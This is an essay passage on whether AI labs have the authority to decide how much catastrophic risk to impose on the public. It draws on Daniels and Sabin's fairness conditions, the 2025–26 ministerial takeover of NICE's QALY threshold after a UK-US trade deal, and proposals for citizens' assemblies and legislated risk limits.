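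## Can a fair procedure give a private company the right to decide?

A lab could publish exactly how much compute it spends on safety, hear every appeal and pass every audit, and people outside it could still ask what gives it the right to decide how much danger they must live with. Daniels and Sabin called this the question of legitimacy and distinguished it from the question of fairness. But they were writing about institutions that already had some authority from outside their own procedures. An American insurer's members have enrolled in it, even if they had little choice, and regulators can overrule it. NICE works under the Health and Social Care Act 2012, and voters can remove the ministers who oversee it.

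Most of the people whom a release puts at risk have never dealt with the lab, unlike its customers, who have at least accepted its terms of service. If a model helped someone start a pandemic, the disease could kill a fisherman in Indonesia who cannot vote for any government that regulates the lab.

### Power that nobody granted

In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, Abiri (2026) argues that good procedure inside a company cannot fill this gap. One example is Meta's Oversight Board, a court-like body that reviews the company's decisions about individual posts and publishes its reasoning. The board can make those decisions less arbitrary, but its rulings do not justify Meta's executives having so much power over public speech. Abiri cites the legal scholar Rory Van Loo, who pointed out that a company can adopt fair procedures without getting its authority from the consent of the people it governs.

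Abiri uses "legitimacy" in the sociological sense of a widespread belief that those in power hold it rightfully. Daniels and Sabin meant moral authority, which a decision-maker can lack even if most people believe otherwise. The argument works in both senses. Suppose Anthropic set up an independent board that heard appeals against its releases and always gave careful reasons. The board would have only the authority Anthropic could give it, and Anthropic has no authority over the fisherman.

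Rost rated labs' voluntary commitments "failing" on legitimacy, because the companies define the risks, choose the tests and judge their own compliance without any democratic authorisation. This is one person's rating, and it conflates public justification with democratic authorisation. Rost's stated test was whether an arrangement's decisions are publicly justified in terms that the people subject to it could reasonably accept. A lab that met Daniels and Sabin's conditions might pass that test without having democratic authorisation.

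*Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) distinguishes two objections to leaving AI's values to experts. The first is that experts may serve the public badly. The second is that they impose their values on other people or dominate them, which is objectionable even if the results are good. A fair procedure helps with the first objection, because a lab that publishes its reasons and hears appeals will probably make fewer mistakes. It does much less about the second, because the lab is still deciding for people who haven't given it permission. Similarly, someone who invests a neighbour's savings without permission wrongs the neighbour, even if the savings grow and the neighbour gets monthly reports.

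The objection can go too far, since carmakers and chemical plants also put strangers at risk without asking them. But they do so within limits that a legislature or regulator has set, and no legislature has yet said how high a risk of catastrophe a frontier lab may take.

### A company that will decide anyway

Labs will keep deciding when to release models until someone stops them, and the people affected are better off if labs have to explain those decisions. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) therefore starts with what one lab can do alone. It asks each lab to say publicly who inside the company can stop a model, who outside checks the decision, and what happens when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check it. An answer has to include a named person, a date, a number that someone else can measure, and a procedure for stopping a model that the lab has used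 or tested. A lab that has never used or tested such a procedure should say so. Later, a contract would give an outsider the power to stop the lab, and a law would make that arrangement last.

Rosenbacke and colleagues examined fifty older mechanisms, such as the referee and the second signature, and found that almost all began as a single rule that one party adopted without waiting for the rest. Banking supervision, for example, began as an agreement among the banks being supervised and became legally binding only later. This is encouraging, but the fifty mechanisms all caught on, so we can learn little from them about how often a first step leads nowhere. Anthropic's promise to pause was also a first step, and the company withdrew it. Rosenbacke and colleagues also warn that publishing a record is not enough if the record can't change anything.

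*A Relational Justification of AI Democratization* (Wielinga and Buijsman, 2024) describes an experiment suggesting that explanations alone may not satisfy people. In 2019, Lee and colleagues had groups use an algorithm to divide goods among their members. Explaining how the algorithm worked did not make it seem fairer, but letting the groups discuss and change the division did, even though 80% of them left it as it was. People may have valued the chance to object, or they may have tried other divisions and found none better.

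A lab can also argue that it should decide because it knows most. *Final Authority in AI Governance* (2026), which is mostly about who should control AI inside the businesses that use it, calls this the strongest case for the developer. A developer may notice a jump in a model's ability or signs of misuse that no customer could detect in time, so it may deserve an emergency veto over a catastrophic release. The paper denies that this gives the developer rightful authority over its customers' ordinary decisions.

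The argument from knowledge is also a stronger case for withholding a model than for releasing one. A lab that sees a danger first has good reason to hold the model back. To release it over other people's objections, the lab must also judge how much risk is acceptable, and its engineers have no special expertise in that.

Critics can answer that voluntary procedures make a company's power look legitimate when nobody granted it. A company with an appeals panel can tell legislators that they don't need to create one, and few people will notice that the company wrote the panel's rules. Israel's drug committee kept the public's support without a proper right of appeal, and a lab might also keep public support without one.

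The danger is real, but a lab that kept its reasons secret would be no easier to regulate. How the lab uses its procedure matters more. Daniels and Sabin accept that private insurers may decide for the time being because the public can later change the rules. A lab can use the same defence only while it leaves the public free to overrule it, and it loses that defence if it cites its own panel when lobbying against a binding one. The defence is also weaker for people abroad, such as the fisherman, who, unlike Americans, can't change the law that governs an American lab.

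### Fair steps and unjust results

Even a lab with an undisputed right to decide could follow all four conditions and treat people unjustly. Suppose its filters block 99% of attempts to write scam messages in English but only 80% in Swahili. Before each release, the lab publishes the gap, explains that closing it would take three months and that few customers write in Swahili, and hears an appeal from a Kenyan bank. These reasons are relevant, and a panel could reasonably approve any one release. But a scam attempt in Swahili is twenty times as likely to get through as one in English, and over ten releases the same people bear the worst of the fraud each time.

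In *Justice and procedure* (2009), Rid asked whether accountability for reasonableness makes decisions fair as well as legitimate, and concluded that the answer was "not a clear yes". Rid found Daniels remarkably unclear about what standard of fairness the process was meant to meet. On the reading Rid thought best, a result is fair if it comes from the process and stays within limits that justice sets independently of the process. Rid also thought the four conditions needed more detail and some additions. The same year, the philosophers Sigurd Lauridsen and Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen argued that a legitimate allocation of health care requires more than the framework provides.

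In *Just health*, a reply to Rid and other critics, Daniels said the chapters of his book that apply the framework should already have made Rid's reading clear. He therefore accepted that a fair process can have an unjust result. He added that he had never expected the process to produce agreement about which reasons are relevant, so people may have to vote, by a simple majority or a larger one depending on the institution. A release panel could, for example, approve hosted models by a simple majority but require two-thirds before a lab publishes a model's weights.

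Daniels's answer is more convincing for health care than for AI because he had a theory of justice that ruled out some results in advance. No comparable agreement exists on how much risk a company may impose on strangers, or how unevenly. A rule that no language group may face more than twice the average rate of fraud would settle the Swahili case, but a lab that wrote the rule itself would again face the question of whether it had the right to decide, so someone else has to set such limits. In England, ministers have recently taken over setting one of them.

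### How a trade deal changed NICE's threshold

On 1 December 2025 the British government announced a trade agreement under which the United States would charge no tariffs on British medicines. The Pharmaceutical Journal's *NICE medicines thresholds* reports that, in return, Britain would spend about 25% more on new treatments and NICE's cost-effectiveness threshold would rise from £20,000–£30,000 per QALY to £25,000–£35,000. The government also agreed to limit the rebates that drug companies pay to the NHS.

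Ministers did not yet have the power to set the threshold. Eight days after announcing the deal, the government opened a five-week consultation on giving them that power. It also proposed that NICE should no longer have to consult when changing its methods to follow a minister's direction. The Department of Health and Social Care said a separate NICE consultation on carrying out an instruction would be unnecessary.

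The Department of Health and Social Care's *Changes to NICE regulations* (2026) reports 203 responses, of which 76% opposed dropping the duty to consult and 14% supported it. Organisations opposed it at a similar rate to individuals (60 out of 76). In written answers about the scope of the new power, 40% raised political interference. When the department asked whether the power should cover only the standard threshold, 57% disagreed, some because they wanted ministers to have no power at all and others because they wanted ministers to control more of NICE's methods. The respondents had chosen to take part, so these percentages do not measure public opinion, but they show that the government had failed to persuade many of the people who follow NICE most closely.

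The government went ahead anyway. The new regulations came into force on 24 March 2026, and NICE began using the higher range in April.

The government argued that the threshold is a matter of public policy because it reflects how much of the health budget should go to new treatments. On this view, elected ministers should set it, while NICE keeps control of its other methods and processes. NICE accepted that the elected government should decide overall spending in a tax-funded health service.

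Whether this argument succeeds depends on what the threshold is for. If it represents what the country is willing to pay for new medicines, ministers are the right people to choose it. But NICE has also used it to estimate how much health other patients lose when the NHS buys a drug. Ministers cannot decide the size of that loss, because it is a fact about hospitals and clinics. They may choose to pay more for a QALY from a new drug than for one from a hip operation, but they should say so openly.

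The department gave a weaker reason for dropping the duty to consult. It said that NICE could not meaningfully consult on the substance of a direction, because doing so would undermine the position that the decision belongs to the elected government. But governments often consult on decisions that are theirs to make. This one had just done so, and had overruled most of the people who replied without losing authority. NICE may still consult on how to carry out a direction, and had already begun such a consultation in January.

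The Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to announcement on UK-US pharmaceuticals deal* collects comments from both sides. Francis Ruiz, a health policy adviser who once worked for NICE, saw no sign of "any considered technical analysis" behind the rise and said it set a precedent for overtly political negotiation. Huseyin Naci of the London School of Economics expected companies to raise their prices to the new limit, so the NHS would pay more for the same health benefits. Medical charities and the drug industry welcomed faster access to new medicines.

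Karl Claxton, who led the York research on the cost of a QALY, gave the most alarming estimate. If the whole deal cost the NHS £3 billion a year, he expected 15,971 additional deaths and the loss of 352,000 QALYs annually. That implies about £8,500 per QALY, well below his team's earlier estimate of £13,000, at which the loss would be about 231,000 QALYs. The health secretary, Wes Streeting, thought the deal would cost closer to £1 billion, which would reduce either estimate of the loss by two-thirds. The estimates are very uncertain, but they all imply serious harm to patients nobody can identify.

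The people who gain are much easier to count than those who lose. *15,000 patients per year could benefit from higher NICE thresholds, manufacturers say* (Marshall, 2026) reports an estimate that the drug industry's trade association published in November, based on early data. The Department of Health and Social Care gave no figures for gains or losses when it assessed the new power, because only a later direction would have any effect. In September the chairs of six parliamentary committees asked the National Audit Office to examine whether the deal was good value, and complained that there was no comprehensive impact assessment (Bone, 2026, *Parliamentary committees ask National Audit Office to look at UK–US pharmaceuticals deal*). Campaigners had already said in May that they were taking the government to court, according to *The US pharma deal is a crime against UK healthcare* (Dearden,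 2026).

The ministers had a much better claim to authority than any lab has, but their procedure fell short of the four conditions. They promised the result before consulting anyone and did not publish an estimate of who would lose. The episode also shows that which reasons meet the relevance condition depends on who decides. When a decision moves from a health body to a government, reasons unrelated to health become relevant. A patient waiting for a hip operation has little reason, as a patient, to accept a longer wait for the sake of drug exports, but as a citizen she might accept it because exports support jobs and bring in tax revenue.

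### Letting a government set the limit

A legislature or regulator could set the acceptable risk for frontier models, and labs could apply it to each release, publish their reasons and hear appeals. England now divides the work between ministers and NICE in much the same way. Ziosi and colleagues see an open problem in getting developers to apply their criteria for acceptable risk consistently enough for outsiders to compare them. A single legal limit would help with that and, at least within one country, would stop a careless lab from lowering the standard for the others.

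The trade deal shows the main danger, which is that a government could loosen its limit on AI risk in return for new data centres or lower tariffs. The strangers who bore the risk would be no better represented than the patients waiting for hip operations, and national advantage would count as a reason again. A legislature could make such bargains harder by requiring ministers to publish a costed assessment and consult before they change the limit. It could also set a date for reviewing the limit. Even Chris Sampson, an economist who criticised the lack of evidence behind NICE's new threshold, thought the planned three-year review set a valuable precedent.

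A public body also needs enough power to apply the limit. Rost notes that ministers created Britain's AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, without legislation and that its mandate shifted twice in 15 months. In early 2026 it still could not block a release or compel a lab to disclose anything.

In *Democratic AI is Possible*, Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2025) argue that government action is crucial but not enough, because companies are closer to the facts and can act faster, governments may themselves be undemocratic, and AI's effects cross borders. The point about borders is the hardest to answer. The claim about speed is less persuasive, since the British government took only about four months to apply a higher threshold after announcing it.

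### Citizens' assemblies and graded transfers

Ovadya and colleagues would instead have both labs and governments hand some decisions to democratic bodies. Their usual model is a citizens' assembly, in which people chosen by lot to represent the wider population hear evidence, deliberate and decide a defined question. They think the moral case for giving up a decision is strongest when the decision affects third parties who can't reasonably avoid the effects, and the effects are large enough to justify the cost. One of their examples is setting the safety thresholds a model must meet before release.

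They describe six levels at which an organisation can transfer a decision. Their examples are rules about AI and persuasion, but the same levels would work for a release threshold.

| Level | What the lab gives up | How it might work for a release threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | The lab sets the threshold |
| 1 | Nothing formal, but it asks for advice | An assembly recommends a threshold, and the lab interprets the advice as it likes |
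| 2 | Control of the default | The assembly's threshold applies unless the lab vetoes it by a process fixed in advance |
| 3 | The veto | The lab must apply the assembly's threshold if that is feasible |
| 4 | The choice of when to ask | A new assembly meets automatically when a model reaches a certain test score |
| 5 | Control of the whole arrangement | Democratic bodies decide when assemblies meet and how they work |

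The levels make it harder for a lab to exaggerate how much decision-making power it has given up. Ovadya and colleagues place Anthropic's 2023 exercise, in which members of the public proposed rules for a chatbot, at about level 1. Meta's Oversight Board reaches level 4 for individual posts, because its rulings bind the company, but only level 1 for its advice on general policy. A high level does not make a body democratic, since the Board's members are not meant to represent the public.

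A higher level can also be worse, because an assembly that understood little about biological weapons could bind a lab to a bad threshold. Ovadya and colleagues therefore want people to check how well informed and representative a body is before it gets more power, and whether the company can legally bind itself to the result. Level 2 might suit a first attempt. The lab could veto a threshold that its experts thought dangerously loose, but only in public and on grounds it had already published.

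Deciding whom the assembly should represent is harder. An assembly of 1,000 people drawn by lot from the whole world would include only about 40 Americans, and the American government would be unlikely to let it control an American company. If it included only Americans, the fisherman would still have no say.

AI could help a worldwide assembly by summarising arguments and finding common ground. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) finds that parts of this approach can work in carefully designed settings, but does not claim that they work reliably everywhere. It also warns that such systems can make people's preferences more alike and concentrate power in whoever controls them, so an assembly judging Anthropic's next release should not have to use a model that Anthropic runs.

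These arrangements only partly answer the objection about authority. A company that convenes an assembly chooses the question it considers and the population its members come from, and could usually end the arrangement. The assembly would have a much stronger claim to authority if a law required it and protected its decisions.

### The case against more participation

The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich doubts that wider participation is the right aim. In *Against “Democratizing AI”* (2022), he argues that the demand to involve more people in more decisions about AI rests on weak grounds, because it does not answer a need for legitimation. He also argues that such participation duplicates institutions that already govern AI, uses so many resources that it leads to injustice, is morally short-sighted in ways that create new problems, and is the wrong kind of response to the injustices that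 motivate it. He would rather improve the democratic quality of the administrative and executive bodies that carry out collective decisions.

The first two objections are less convincing for frontier releases than for most uses of AI. A company that might contribute to a pandemic has more to justify than a shop that uses software to predict its sales, which needs no public mandate. Existing institutions also do not yet do what an assembly would do, since American state laws on frontier labs mostly require disclosure. The objection about resources is stronger. People who work long hours or care for children find it hardest to attend meetings, so if every lab held an assembly for every model, the people with time to spare would end up speaking for everyone else.

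In *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025) identify eight arguments against democratising AI that seem plausible at first but rest on misconceptions. They accept that democratisation may have real drawbacks, and warn only against dismissing it too early. Himmelreich does not reject democracy in AI either, so much of the disagreement is about where the public should have a say.

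For releases, the two positions fit together fairly well. One assembly every few years could advise on how much risk is acceptable, which would take far less of people's time than a vote on every model. An elected legislature could then set the limit, and a regulator could apply it, give its reasons and hear appeals. Himmelreich's concern would be how well the regulator did that work. The British government's treatment of NICE shows why this matters. Voters had chosen the government, but patients had no proper chance to challenge the new threshold before ministers promised it to another country.
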